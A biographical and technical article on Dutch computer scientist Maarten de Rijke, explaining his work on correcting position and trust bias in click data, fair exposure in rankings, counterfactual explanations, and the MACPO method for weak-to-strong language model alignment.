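# Maarten de Rijke on trustworthy AI and weak-to-strong alignment

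## Career, and how search engines learn from biased clicks

Maarten de Rijke, born in Vlissingen in 1961, is a Dutch computer scientist who works on information retrieval, the study of search engines, recommender systems and other systems that find and order information. He is Distinguished University Professor of Artificial Intelligence and Information Retrieval at the University of Amsterdam. He is also scientific director of the Innovation Center for Artificial Intelligence (ICAI), a Dutch network of research laboratories that universities share with outside partners.

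De Rijke came to computing through philosophy. By his own account in *Maarten de Rijke*, a University of Amsterdam profile from around 2018, he left school without much drive, worked and travelled for three years, and then enrolled in philosophy because he was curious how language carries knowledge about the world. He needed more mathematics to pursue that question, so he took a second degree in it. He finished philosophy in 1989 and mathematics in 1990, both with distinction. In 1993 he defended a doctorate on extended modal logics under the logician Johan van Benthem. Modal logic is the formal study of notions such as necessity and possibility. After a postdoc at CWI, the Dutch national institute for mathematics and computer science, and a fellowship at the University of Warwick, he joined the University of Amsterdam in 1998 and became a full professor in 2004.

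By then he had left logic for information retrieval because, as he explains it, at some point "you want to do something with the theories that you develop". He chose question answering, in which a system returns an answer instead of the list of documents an ordinary search engine gives. Search engines of the time relied largely on matching words in the query to words in the document. This works badly for finding answers because people who ask a question do not yet know the words of the answer. That problem led him to machine learning.

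The University of Amsterdam made de Rijke a University Professor on 1 September 2018 to develop algorithms that learn from their users' behaviour. The Association for Computing Machinery named him a Fellow in its 2024 class, as ICAI announced in *Maarten de Rijke named ACM Fellow*. According to his University of Amsterdam biography, he has supervised more than 100 PhD students and published over 1,200 papers. Nearly all of the papers are co-authored.

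### Clicks as evidence of relevance

A ranking is the ordered list of items that a search or recommender system shows. To improve it, engineers need to know which items people find relevant. They can pay annotators to grade items, but this is slow and expensive, and annotators do not always want what users want. Clicks cost next to nothing and come from the users themselves, but they are subject to position bias. People tend to look at, and so click on, items near the top regardless of relevance. A system that learns from raw clicks will therefore tend to keep the same items at the top.

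The usual remedy starts from a simple model of how a click comes about. The user has to examine the item and has to find it relevant, and the model treats these as separate factors:

P(click) = propensity × relevance

In the position-based click model, the probability that a user examines an item, called propensity, depends only on the item's position, while relevance depends on the item and the query. The model dates from 2008, and Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis still treat it as a foundation of the field in *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026). In 2017, Thorsten Joachims and two colleagues brought the matching correction to ranking by dividing each click by the propensity of its position.

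In an invented example, item A sits at rank 1, where the propensity is 0.9, and gets 450 clicks in 1,000 views. Item B sits at rank 5, where the propensity is 0.3, and gets 240 clicks in 1,000 views. A has the higher click rate, 45% to 24%, but users examined A about 900 times and B only about 300 times. The estimated relevance is 450/900 = 0.5 for A and 240/300 = 0.8 for B, so B should rank above A.

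The correction needs true propensities, which are harder to find than the example suggests. If A always appears at rank 1 and B always at rank 5, a propensity of 0.6 at rank 5 and a relevance of 0.4 for B would also produce 240 clicks, and A would then belong above B. Both readings fit the log equally well. Showing B at rank 1 for a while would distinguish them, since B would draw clicks on 72% of views under the first reading and 36% under the second. Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025), in *Unidentified and Confounded?*, cite a general result that the two factors can be identified from logs only if swaps of items connect all the positions. A company that never varies its rankings therefore cannot learn its propensities from clicks under this model.

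### When users trust the ranking

Dividing clicks by their propensities fails if the click model is wrong, even when the propensities are exact. People click on high-ranked items partly because they trust the search engine to put good items there. This trust bias adds clicks that relevance does not explain, whereas position bias only removes clicks.

Vardasbi, Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2020), in *When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work*, start from a model in which an examined item can look relevant when it is not, and more often so near the top. The click probability at rank k then takes the form

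P(click) = α × relevance + β

where α and β vary with the rank, and β is the rate of clicks on items with no relevance at all. Suppose that at rank 1 users who examine an irrelevant item click on it 20% of the time, and always click on a relevant one. With a propensity of 0.9, β is 0.18 and α is 0.72. A worthless item at rank 1 collects 180 clicks per 1,000 views, and division by 0.9 turns these into a relevance of 0.2. A larger divisor would shrink the error but would also shrink the scores of good items. The right divisor depends on the item's relevance, which is the unknown. Vardasbi and his co-authors proved that no set of divisors works in general. The exception is the unlikely case in which trust changes from rank to rank by the same ratio for relevant and irrelevant items.

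Their solution is an affine correction, which both subtracts and divides: (click − β)/α. Item A's click rate of 0.45 becomes (0.45 − 0.18)/0.72 = 0.375, down from 0.5. Every view without a click now counts slightly against an item, and the penalty is heaviest where undeserved clicks are most common. The older method, which only divides, is the special case where β is zero.

Vardasbi and colleagues tested it on two public collections of about 30,000 search queries each, with documents graded by annotators. They trained a mediocre "production" ranker on 20 queries, used it to rank documents, and simulated up to 8 million clicks under two levels of position bias and two of trust bias. The ranker trained on uncorrected clicks stopped improving after about 300,000 clicks. Dividing by propensity worked better but still fell well short of training on the true grades. Above one million clicks, the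 affine correction beat every alternative in every setting, and under mild position bias it came close to the ranker trained on the true grades. With few clicks, it was no better than the alternatives and sometimes slightly worse.

The simulated users clicked exactly as the trust model assumes, so the experiment shows that the correction works if real people click that way, but not whether they do. An earlier analysis of real clicks, from which the team took its levels of trust bias, gives some evidence that they do, because the trust model fitted those clicks better than position bias alone.

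### Small propensities and safe deployment

Dividing by a small propensity can also make estimates vary widely. For example, an item with a relevance of 0.5 at a position with a propensity of 0.01 should get an average of one click in 200 views, and each click counts as 100. One click gives the correct estimate of 0.5. But more than a third of the time the item gets no clicks, so its estimated relevance is zero. Three clicks give an estimate of 1.5, which is impossible for a probability. The estimate is right on average but often badly wrong for a single log. A ranking learned from a short log can therefore be worse than the one already in use.

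Gupta, Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2023), in *Safe Deployment for Counterfactual Learning to Rank with Exposure-Based Risk Minimization*, add a penalty for straying from the production ranking. They compare rankings by exposure, the attention an item can expect from the positions at which it appears (a quantity that also matters for fairness). The system then maximizes

estimated clicks − √[ (Z/N) × ((1 − δ)/δ) × D ]

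Here N is the number of logged interactions, Z is the total examination that a ranking receives, and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. D measures how much the new ranking changes the distribution of exposure, and equals 1 when nothing changes. If the click model holds, the true performance is at least the value of this expression with probability 1 − δ.

If items A and B are the only two on the page, swapping them raises the expected clicks per view from 0.69 to 0.87, a gain of 0.18, but also raises D from 1 to 2.33. With δ at 5% and 100 logged interactions, the penalty grows by about 0.25, more than the gain, so A stays on top. With 1,000 interactions and the same estimates, the penalty grows by only 0.08, so B moves up.

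The experiment used three public collections, a production ranker trained on 3% of the annotators' grades, pages of five documents, and between 100 and a billion simulated interactions. It scored the top five results with NDCG, on which a perfect order gets 1. On the Microsoft collection, MSLR-WEB30k, the production ranker scored 0.435. After 400 interactions, the standard correction scored 0.389 and the safe method 0.434. After a billion, the standard correction reached 0.481 and the safe method 0.480, so caution barely lowered the final score. The safe method needed 89% to 97% fewer interactions than the standard correction to match the production ranker. It still performed poorly for a short time at the start, because it had to estimate the production ranker's behaviour from the log.

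All of this assumes the simple click model, and the simulated users behaved as it predicts. In *Practical and Robust Safety Guarantees for Advanced Counterfactual Learning to Rank*, Gupta, Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2024) first extended the penalty to cover trust bias, then proposed proximal ranking policy optimization (PRPO), which makes no assumptions about users. PRPO caps the reward for moving an item. With a cap of 15%, an item from rank 8 gains almost nothing by rising above rank 6, however many clicks it has.

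Gupta and colleagues tested PRPO on simulated users who deliberately clicked on the wrong results. With fixed caps, the worst drops below the production ranker were about 12%, 10% and 20% on the three collections. The penalty method did far worse, and more clicks made it worse still, because its penalty fades as data accumulate. PRPO's cap also limits improvements. Gupta and colleagues suggest loosening it as the log grows, which restores the gains but eventually removes the protection. They call PRPO's safety "unconditional", but that holds only while the cap stays in place.

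Shashank Gupta lists who did what in both papers in his thesis, *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* (2025). He wrote the software, ran the experiments, drafted the text and shared the formal analysis with Harrie Oosterhuis. De Rijke contributed to the ideas and the method, supervised the work, checked results and secured the funding.

### What eye-tracking shows about carousels

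Click logs don't record which items a user examined, so all these methods have to infer it. An eye-tracker can come close to observing it. *Following the Eye-Tracking Evidence* (Kang, de Rijke and Oosterhuis, 2026) used eye-tracking data to test whether assumptions from web search hold for carousel interfaces, the stacked rows of sideways-swiping items familiar from Netflix. The data came from *RecGaze*, a dataset by de Leon-Martinez, Kang and colleagues, including De Rijke. In it, 87 people each looked at 30 screens and picked one film per screen to watch. Each screen held ten rows of fifteen films, with five films per row visible at a time. Removing accidental clicks left 2,375 screens.

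Four assumptions about how people browse rows of films proved wrong. Attention had a second peak at the top right instead of fading steadily from the top left, and after a swipe people started from the right-hand side. They did not work through the rows in order, and they did not stop at the film they chose, since they had usually also looked at films to its right. They mostly ignored the row titles, which designers intend as guides. People looked at the first film of the top row on 90.82% of screens, but at that row's title on only 25.77%.

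The remaining assumption, which matters most for the corrections, is that once a user has examined an item, its position no longer affects whether they click on it. The rows appeared in random order, so if the assumption holds, films in the same column of different rows should get equal click rates among people who looked at them.

| Column | Row 1: clicks per examined film | Row 6: clicks per examined film | p-value |
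|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 3.4% | 0.076 |
| 2 | 3.9% | 1.3% | below 0.001 |
| 3 | 3.3% | 1.5% | 0.003 |
| 4 | 2.4% | 2.0% | 0.479 |
| 5 | 2.0% | 2.2% | 0.661 |

In two of the five columns, the top row did significantly better. Kang and colleagues regard this as enough to reject the assumption for this dataset. The evidence is somewhat weaker than the p-values indicate, because the tests count every view as a separate observation even though everyone saw the same 30 screens and each cell held at most 30 different films. Some of the gap could come from which films happened to be in the top row. The study also covers only one interface and one task, and it does not address the use of these corrections in ordinary search lists.

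If the finding holds, dividing by propensity is the wrong correction for carousels even when the propensities are perfect. In column 2, it would rate films in the top row three times as relevant as a statistically similar set in row 6. The pattern resembles trust bias, so an affine correction with its own α and β for every cell might help, though the study did not test one. Kang (2026) is working on a different model in *From Click Modeling to Offline and Off-Policy Evaluation in Carousel Recommendation*. It treats a click as a choice among all the films a user has considered, so a film's chance of being clicked depends on its neighbours, which neither correction allows for.

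The 2023 safety guarantee does not apply to carousels either, because its proof assumes the simple click model. PRPO's cap does not depend on how people click, but it uses a table of how much each position is worth, and the existing tables for carousels assume that attention fades steadily from the top left.

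## Fair exposure in rankings and explanations of predictions

The corrections for biased clicks aim to give searchers better results, but rankings also affect the people behind the items, such as sellers, job seekers and authors. Position bias can turn a tiny difference in relevance into a large difference in attention. De Rijke and his co-authors have studied how to share attention more fairly, and how to explain a model's predictions to the people they affect.

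### Exposure in proportion to merit

A fair ranking system usually does not show every user the same order. It draws each order from a lottery, so an item's exposure is an average over many draws:

exposure of item i = Σ over positions j of P(i appears at j) × attention at j

In 2018, Ashudeep Singh and Thorsten Joachims proposed that a ranking is fair if exposure divided by merit is the same for every item. Merit here usually means relevance to the query.

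In an invented example, two items have relevance 0.51 and 0.49, and the two positions get attention 1.0 and 0.6. A fixed order gives the first item 67% more exposure for 4% more relevance. If the first item is instead on top 54% of the time, the average exposures become 0.816 and 0.784, exactly proportional to relevance. The relevance users see, weighted by attention, falls only slightly, from 0.804 to 0.800. An exact match is not always possible. If the relevances were 0.9 and 0.1, the first item would need nine times the exposure of the second, but ranking it on top every time would give it only 1.67 times as much.

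For longer lists, Singh and Joachims use linear programming to find a table of probabilities, one for each item at each position, that gives users the most relevance while keeping exposure fair. A theorem by Birkhoff and von Neumann guarantees that some lottery over complete rankings produces exactly those probabilities.

### Items that stand out

This calculation assumes that attention depends only on position. Sarvi, Heuss and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Effect of Outliers in Fair Ranking*, tested what happens when one item looks different from its neighbours. They used webcams to track the eyes of 40 university students and staff. One pair of pages imitated Amazon's results for "smart phone", and another imitated a site for research papers. One page in each pair had an outlier, such as a phone at position 3 with a higher price, coloured tags and a longer description.

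On the pages without an outlier, attention fell from top to bottom. On the pages with one, people looked most often and longest at the outlier, and on the shopping page they also tended to look at it first. The study used only one page of each kind per scenario, so it shows that outliers can redirect attention, but not how strongly they usually do. When an outlier gets more attention than its position implies, correcting its clicks by dividing them by the usual propensity overstates its relevance.

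The team's remedy, OMIT, adds to the linear program a penalty for outliers in the top ten. They tested it on academic search data from TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations, and treated papers with unusual citation counts as outliers. On the 2020 data, the average number of outliers in the top ten fell from 1.04 to 0.18. NDCG, a measure of relevance, rose from 0.356 to 0.366, and about nine in ten outliers were irrelevant anyway.

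Fairness between groups of authors hardly changed. Per unit of relevance, papers from the disadvantaged group got 27% as much exposure as the others before and 28% after. A strict version of the program found no solution for 46% of the queries, so the team had to loosen its constraints. The team also still calculated exposure from position alone in its fairness scores.

*Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation* (Heuss, Sarvi and de Rijke, 2022) presents FELIX, a method that tries to avoid pages with outliers without changing any item's chance of appearing at any position. If we don't know how attention spreads over such pages, we can't tell whether a lottery that includes them is fair.

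FELIX can do this because different lotteries can produce the same table of probabilities. Suppose a page has room for two of four equally relevant papers, A, B, C and D. One lottery shows A with B half the time and C with D the other half. Another does the same with the pairs A with C and B with D. If each pair appears in both orders equally often, the two lotteries give every paper the same exposure. If A and C are famous and B and D are obscure, the second lottery avoids pages on which one paper stands out. FELIX builds a lottery, keeps the pages without outliers, and pools the rest into a new table from which it builds another lottery. It repeats this up to 20 times. Any remaining pages with outliers stay in the lottery, because removing them would change the papers' exposure.

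Heuss and her co-authors tested FELIX on 112 queries from the 2020 TREC data, with ten papers per page.

| Method | Relevance (NDCG, higher is better) | Distance from fair exposure (lower is better) | Chance of a page with an outlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order by predicted relevance | 0.370 | 7.22 | 0.41 |
| Random order | 0.249 | 6.29 | 0.47 |
| Fair lottery, one round | 0.279 | 6.23 | 0.39 |
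| OMIT | 0.273 | 6.34 | 0.33 |
| FELIX, 20 rounds | 0.279 | 6.22 | 0.20 |

FELIX halved the chance of an outlier page without further loss of relevance or fairness. OMIT did worse than in its own study, partly because it looks for papers that stand out in the whole list of candidates, while this test counted those that stood out among the ten on the page.

Fair exposure gave users worse results here, which is a common objection to it. Relevance was 25% lower than with the fixed order, and closer to that of a random order. The random order was also almost as fair by this measure. In a second test that ranked full lists, the loss was 13% and not statistically significant, but the fairness score hardly improved either. The invented example made the loss of relevance look small because it used the true relevances, whereas the real lotteries divided attention according to a model's predictions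 of relevance, which can be wrong.

The guarantee also holds only on average. If a search is run only once, one of two nearly equal items still gets the top position, so Heuss and colleagues recommend the approach for frequent queries. They add that job search would also need a correction for historical bias. Exposure in proportion to merit does not correct this bias, because if past discrimination has lowered a group's relevance scores, the group also gets less exposure in the lottery. Whoever runs the system is therefore responsible for the definition of merit as well as for the ranking.

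### Popular items with high ratings

Unequal exposure can also start in the data a recommender learns from. Popularity bias means a few items get most of the ratings, and positivity bias means people mostly rate things they like. In *Going Beyond Popularity and Positivity Bias*, Huang, Oosterhuis and colleagues (2024) studied the two together as "multifactorial bias", in which both the item and the rating's value affect whether a rating enters the data. In *The Unfairness of Multifactorial Bias in Recommendation*, Mansoury, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that high ratings cluster on popular items in four public datasets, and examined how this affects exposure.

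They first changed the top ratings of the most popular items to the lowest rating. Recommendations spread over more items but became less accurate. Some of that loss may be an artefact of the test data, which had the same bias towards popular items.

Their gentler, practical remedy replaces each rating with its percentile among the ratings of the same item. For example, one film might have the ratings 3, 4 and seven 5s, and another 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4 and 5. A 4 then becomes 20 for the first film and 80 for the second, while a 5 becomes 90 for both. This way, a good rating doesn't count for much if nearly everyone else loved the film.

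Mansoury and colleagues trained six recommendation algorithms on the original ratings and on the percentiles. Using percentiles generally made exposure more even, though the main exception was one algorithm on the Yelp restaurant data. Accuracy rose in several cases and fell in others. For one algorithm on Google's business reviews, nDCG fell by 1.22% while three measures of exposure improved by 17% to 19%. For another, on the MovieLens film ratings, nDCG fell by 7.61% while the exposure measures improved by 48% to 85%.

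Exposure can remain very uneven despite these percentages. In one MovieLens test, a second program picked each user's ten films from a shortlist. On a scale where 1 is perfectly even, equality of exposure was 0.05 with percentiles and a shortlist of 20, and 0.006 with the original ratings and a shortlist of 100. The first figure is about eight times the second, but both are close to zero. Unlike the definition behind FELIX, this scale doesn't account for an item's merit. Percentiles also mean little for an item with only two or three ratings. The team removed such items from some of the datasets, so the study doesn't show whether the method helps the most obscure ones.

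### The nearest input that changes a prediction

A person affected by a model's decision may want to know the reason for it. Lucic, Haned and de Rijke (*Why Does My Model Fail?*, 2019) cite European data protection law, which gives people a right to know the logic behind automatic processing of their data. They also note that financial rules in the United States and Canada have limited banks to simple credit models that staff can explain.

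A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change to an input that would have changed the model's output, for example "had your income been €1,000 higher, you would have got the loan". If the output varies smoothly with the input, gradient descent can find such a change by repeatedly nudging the input in the direction that most changes the prediction.

This fails for decision trees, which many companies use. A tree sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether income exceeds a threshold. As income rises, the answer stays the same until income crosses the threshold, then jumps, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives the search no direction.

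Lucic, Haned and colleagues (2019), in *FOCUS*, solve this by building a smooth copy of the model. Each test becomes an S-shaped curve centred on its threshold:

degree of passing = 1 / (1 + exp(−σ × (value − threshold)))

The number σ sets how steep the curve is. With a threshold of 0.5 and σ = 10, a value of 0.40 passes to degree 0.27, and a value of 0.45 to degree 0.38, so the search can tell that it is getting closer. FOCUS multiplies these degrees along each path through a tree and combines the results across all the trees. It then minimizes

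prediction loss + β × distance from the original input

The prediction loss is the smooth copy's probability for the old outcome, and it drops to zero once the original model's prediction changes. The weight β sets how much the distance matters. The search first moves away from the original input until the prediction flips, then moves back as close as it can. Because the search uses the original model to check whether the prediction has flipped, errors in the smooth copy cannot produce a false counterfactual.

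The experiments covered wine quality, loan defaults, reoffending and online purchases. FOCUS found a valid counterfactual for every case in all 42 settings, although the team chose the search parameters partly to achieve this. In 36 of those settings they compared it with Feature Tweaking, an older method that changes the input just enough to flip one tree's prediction, which may not flip the whole model's. FOCUS found closer counterfactuals on average in 20 settings and more distant ones in 8, with no significant difference in the rest. FOCUS did best on models with many trees, while Feature Tweaking often did better on single trees. Compared with DACE, a method that also tries to avoid unusual combinations of values, FOCUS found closer counterfactuals in 5 of 6 settings. DACE found counterfactuals for only 10% to 45% of cases, and the free version of its solver could not handle the six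 larger models.

### Changes that people cannot make

The nearest counterfactual may be implausible or impossible for a person to bring about. For one loan applicant, FOCUS generated a counterfactual with a credit score 62 points higher and a 58-point cut in the share of available credit in use. Nobody can raise a credit score directly, and someone with several dependents may be unable to pay down debt. Which counterfactual is nearest also depends on how the program measures distance. One measure produced two large changes for this applicant, and another produced many small ones. Two further measures produced opposite changes in the share of accounts with a balance.

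Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan made a broader version of this objection in 2019. They argued that changes in the data do not necessarily correspond to real actions, that putting features on a common numerical scale does not make them comparable, and that changing something to improve one decision can harm other parts of a person's life. The lender may also replace the model before the applicant has made the change.

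The FOCUS team accept these points and reply that counterfactuals should be a "menu of options" in a process that involves people. They could have barred changes to features such as age, as related methods do. But then the developer would decide what is possible for everyone, and applicants would never learn that the model uses their age, so they could not contest it. This is a good argument for showing impossible changes as evidence of how the model works. It is a weaker argument for offering them as advice, because an applicant who gets only impossible changes still does not know what to do. The lender would have to help find a realistic option and answer any challenge to the features its model uses.

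### Explaining forecasting errors to retail staff

The FOCUS experiments measured distances and did not test whether people understood the explanations. Lucic, Haned and de Rijke had tested a related kind of explanation on people, using sales forecasts for 563 stores of Ahold Delhaize, a large Dutch retailer. Analysts there were reluctant to adopt a complex model whose mistakes they could not explain. The method takes a forecast that was badly wrong, varies its five most important inputs at random, and records which values would have given a reasonable forecast. In one explanation, advertising costs were 18,161, while the reasonable range was 8,290 to 15,322.

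The ranges are a rough guide. All five inputs were out of range for 48% of the large errors, but also for 24% of the reasonable forecasts. Since only 4% of forecasts had large errors, a forecast with all five inputs out of range would still be reasonable about 92% of the time.

The study had 75 participants from the company and the University of Amsterdam. The 44 who saw explanations used them to judge whether each of two forecasts would be badly wrong, and 84.1% got each one right. When asked how to change the inputs of a third forecast to make it reasonable, 75% answered correctly. The other 31 saw no explanations and did not get these questions, so there is no baseline for how well people would do without explanations.

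Both groups rated their attitudes to the model before and after. Those who saw explanations agreed more strongly at the end that they understood why the model made large errors. But Lucic and colleagues found no significant difference in trust, in support for using the model, or in the belief that its forecasts were mostly reasonable. With 75 people, the study could have missed a small effect. Unchanged trust is not necessarily a failure, since explaining why a forecast went wrong does not make the next one more accurate. Among those who saw explanations, a larger share of the university researchers than of the retail staff trusted the model and supported its use.

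## MACPO: training a strong language model with weaker ones

De Rijke is a co-author of MACPO (multi-agent contrastive preference optimization), a 2024 method for training a large language model when its only supervisors are less capable than it is. Language models learn partly from people's judgments of their answers, and those judgments can be wrong, especially when the question is hard for the person judging. Search engines have a similar problem because they learn from clicks, which are an imperfect guide to relevance.

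### Learning from examples and from preferences

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Developers first train it to predict huge amounts of text. This gives it broad knowledge but does not make it a good assistant, so they then fine-tune it, which means continuing the training on a smaller set of questions with good answers. Fine-tuning makes those answers and similar ones more likely.

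Fine-tuning uses only good answers. Preference optimization uses pairs of answers to the same question, and makes the better one more likely and the worse one less likely. A widely used form is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. It compares the model with a frozen copy from before the training. MACPO uses DPO with an added fine-tuning term, and minimizes

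−log sigmoid( β × [ log(p(good)/p₀(good)) − log(p(bad)/p₀(bad)) ] ) − γ × log p(good)

Here p is an answer's probability under the model, and p₀ is its probability under the frozen copy. The sigmoid, the S-shaped curve from FOCUS, runs from 0 to 1. The number β scales the comparison, and γ, which is 0.2 in MACPO, weights the fine-tuning term.

At the start, the model and its copy are identical, so the DPO part of the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. With β at 0.1, it falls to 0.63 if the good answer becomes twice as likely and the bad one half as likely. It falls by the same amount if the good answer becomes half as likely and the bad one an eighth as likely, because DPO measures only how the good answer's probability changes relative to the bad one's. The fine-tuning term counteracts this by penalizing a low probability for the good answer.

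Before MACPO, De Rijke co-authored *KnowTuning* (Lyu, Shi and colleagues, 2024), which combined fine-tuning and DPO to make a model's answers more complete and accurate. The researchers split reference answers into single facts, picked the facts that were least probable under the model, and fine-tuned it on extra questions about them. For DPO, they made worse versions of the answers by deleting facts, falsifying them or shuffling their order. On a set of general questions, a 7-billion-parameter model then gave 14.4 correct facts per answer, against 7.8 after plain fine-tuning and 11.3 with FactTune, an earlier method that targets factual accuracy. It also gave more wrong facts, 2.4 per answer against 1.9 for each of the other two. The share of correct facts was nearly the same as with FactTune (85.9% against 85.4%), so the main gain over that method was completeness.

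### When the supervisor is the weaker party

Preference data are useful only if someone can tell which answer is better. A person may be unable to judge, for example, a million lines of complicated code written by a model. Weak-to-strong alignment is the attempt to align a more capable model (the strong student) with supervision from less capable ones (the weak teachers).

Nobody can yet test this with people and models that surpass them at everything. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, therefore used small models in place of people. Working at OpenAI, they fine-tuned a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. They also trained a copy of the large model on correct labels to find out how well it could do. Their measure is the share of the gap that the student closes:

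performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 70% and the model with correct labels 80%, the student has recovered half the gap.

The students almost always outperformed their teachers, probably because a large model has already learned much of what it needs from its original training text, so the labels only have to bring this knowledge out. On language tasks such as judging sentiment, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. But they usually recovered only about 10% on the task closest to alignment, predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer.

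A student can also learn its teacher's mistakes. When the student was much larger than its teacher, accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as the student began to fit the teacher's wrong labels. To counter this, Burns and colleagues added a confidence loss, which rewards the student for confident predictions even when they contradict the teacher. The loss did not work in every setting, but for the smallest teacher and the largest student, it raised the median share recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

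### How MACPO works

Lyu, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *MACPO*, object that the confidence loss leaves the teachers as they are and never trains on bad answers. They also wanted to avoid the decline that often sets in when a model trains repeatedly on its own output. In MACPO the teachers and the student therefore learn from each other:

1. The researchers split the training data in half. The first half keeps its human labels, which mark one answer as better and one as worse. The second half keeps only the questions.
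2. They fine-tune three weak teachers on the better answers in the first half. They also fine-tune a second copy of each teacher on the worse answers, so that it misbehaves.
3. One of the good teachers answers the questions in the second half, and the student learns from its answers. A second copy of the student learns from a misbehaving teacher in the same way.
4. All three good teachers answer each question. The student trains on the answer with the lowest perplexity, paired with a bad answer from its own misbehaving copy.
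5. The improved student answers the questions. Each teacher trains on the student's answers, paired with bad answers from its own misbehaving copy.
6. Steps 4 and 5 run three times. The misbehaving copies stay the same throughout.

Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a model:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × Σ log p(token) )

where n is the number of tokens and the sum runs over all of them. This is the inverse of the geometric mean of the token probabilities. In an invented example with answers of four tokens each:

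| Answer from | Token probabilities under the student | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher A | 0.5, 0.4, 0.5, 0.4 | 2.2 |
| Teacher B | 0.9, 0.8, 0.05, 0.5 | 2.7 |
| Teacher C | 0.2, 0.3, 0.2, 0.3 | 4.1 |

The student trains on A's answer. B's tokens have a higher ordinary average probability, but one very improbable token gives B's answer a higher perplexity. The filter has worked if that token is a mistake, but it has discarded the best answer if the token is the correct name of a medicine the student has learned little about. KnowTuning instead uses perplexity to select the least probable facts for training, which makes sense because its reference answers are reliable, whereas MACPO's teachers make mistakes.

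The bad answers come from a copy of the same model so that they resemble the mistakes this model is likely to make. Lowering the probability of an answer the model would hardly ever give changes little.

Yougang Lyu of the University of Amsterdam is the first author, Zhaochun Ren of Leiden University is the corresponding author, and De Rijke is the sixth of seven authors. Lyu and colleagues presented the paper at ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference. The paper's acknowledgements list Dutch Research Council grant KICH3.LTP.20.006, which may fund ROBUST, the trustworthy AI programme that De Rijke leads.

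### Results

The teachers were Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, with 7 to 8 billion parameters each, and the student was Llama 2 70B, with 70 billion. The data came from two public collections in which people had compared AI assistants' answers: HH-RLHF, which has separate sets for helpfulness and harmlessness, and PKU-SafeRLHF, a single set that covers both. The team trained on 10,000 examples from each of the three sets.

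A separate language model, trained to predict human preferences, scored the answers from 0 to 100. The comparison included plain fine-tuning on the teachers' answers and a version of the confidence loss. In RLAIF, a weak teacher graded answers to create preference pairs, while RLCD produced pairs by giving the large model contrasting instructions. In self-rewarding, the student graded its own answers.

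| Method | Helpfulness (HH-RLHF) | Harmlessness (HH-RLHF) | PKU-SafeRLHF | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 38.30 | 58.49 | 51.44 | 49.41 |
| Confidence loss | 37.09 | 59.29 | 50.83 | 49.07 |
| RLCD | 52.77 | 59.23 | 53.77 | 55.26 |
| RLAIF | 45.26 | 56.37 | 59.21 | 53.61 |
| Self-rewarding, best round | 51.79 | 57.77 | 60.14 | 56.57 |
| MACPO, round 1 | 58.06 | 59.20 | 61.16 | 59.47 |
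| MACPO, round 2 | 69.08 | 69.55 | 63.43 | 67.35 |
| MACPO, round 3 | 69.81 | 70.25 | 63.49 | 67.85 |

MACPO finished about 11 points above the best self-training method on average. Its lead over the best alternative was largest for helpfulness, at 17 points, and was only about 3 points on PKU-SafeRLHF. Most of the improvement after the first round came in the second, and the third added half a point. Self-rewarding peaked in its second round and then declined.

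The confidence loss did no better than plain fine-tuning, but this is weak evidence about the original method, which Burns and colleagues designed for choosing between fixed labels. To adapt it to written answers, Lyu and colleagues replaced it with a simple mixture of the teachers' and the student's answers in one training set.

Human judges compared answers to 100 questions from each of the three test sets. They preferred MACPO's answers to self-rewarding's on 80, 66 and 56 questions, preferred self-rewarding's on 11, 19 and 16, and rated the rest as ties. MACPO also clearly beat RLCD and the confidence loss. Its narrowest win was 50 to 23, against RLCD on harmlessness.

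The team tested the method by changing one part at a time. When the student trained on its own good answers instead of the teachers', its scores fell from the second round on. Its scores were much lower when its bad answers came from the misbehaving teachers instead of its own misbehaving copy. Freezing the teachers after their first training also lowered the student's scores. With only one teacher, the student's scores fell after round two on all three sets. Lyu and colleagues attribute the benefit of three teachers to more varied answers, though having three also lets the perplexity filter choose between teachers' answers, which it can't do with one.

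### Doubts about the comparison with human supervision

The experiment has no student trained on correct labels for the second half of the data. The results therefore show that MACPO beat the other methods, but not how close its student's score of 67.85 is to what the student could have reached with correct labels.

MACPO also uses more labeled data than some of the methods it is compared with. Its teachers learn from 5,000 human-approved answers in each set, and their misbehaving copies learn from rejected ones, which plain fine-tuning and self-rewarding don't use. Part of MACPO's lead could come from these extra labels. The second ablation shows that the labels alone are not enough, because bad answers from the teachers' copies also depend on them and worked poorly. In a real case of weak supervision, people would need answers they reliably know to be good or bad for at least some questions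 of the kind they want the stronger model to handle.

The teachers may not have been very weak. Llama 3 8B belongs to a newer generation than the student, so the difference in size overstates the difference in ability. All three teachers also kept improving, and ended with higher scores than the 70-billion-parameter students trained by the other methods. This is good for MACPO as a training method, but it makes the teachers less comparable to human supervisors. A developer can update a small model's parameters in every round, whereas a human supervisor would have to learn from the stronger model's answers, which would be safe only if those answers were already good.

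Burns and colleagues point out two other differences, which also apply to MACPO. Large models may have difficulty imitating a small model's errors, but future models will probably know human behaviour well enough to imitate human errors. Today's models have also been trained on a great deal of human-level text, so good answers are easy to bring out. Abilities beyond the human level might be harder to bring out because the text contains no examples of them.

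The human judges agreed with the automatic score, which makes it less worrying, but both may still favour long answers. In the paper's example about whether Bali is worth visiting, MACPO's answer has more than 100 words and none of the others has more than about 50. GPT-4o, another judge, was explicitly told to consider detail when rating helpfulness. The extra detail may well be useful to a tourist, but such a question does not test supervision of a model whose work the judge cannot check.

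### Later research

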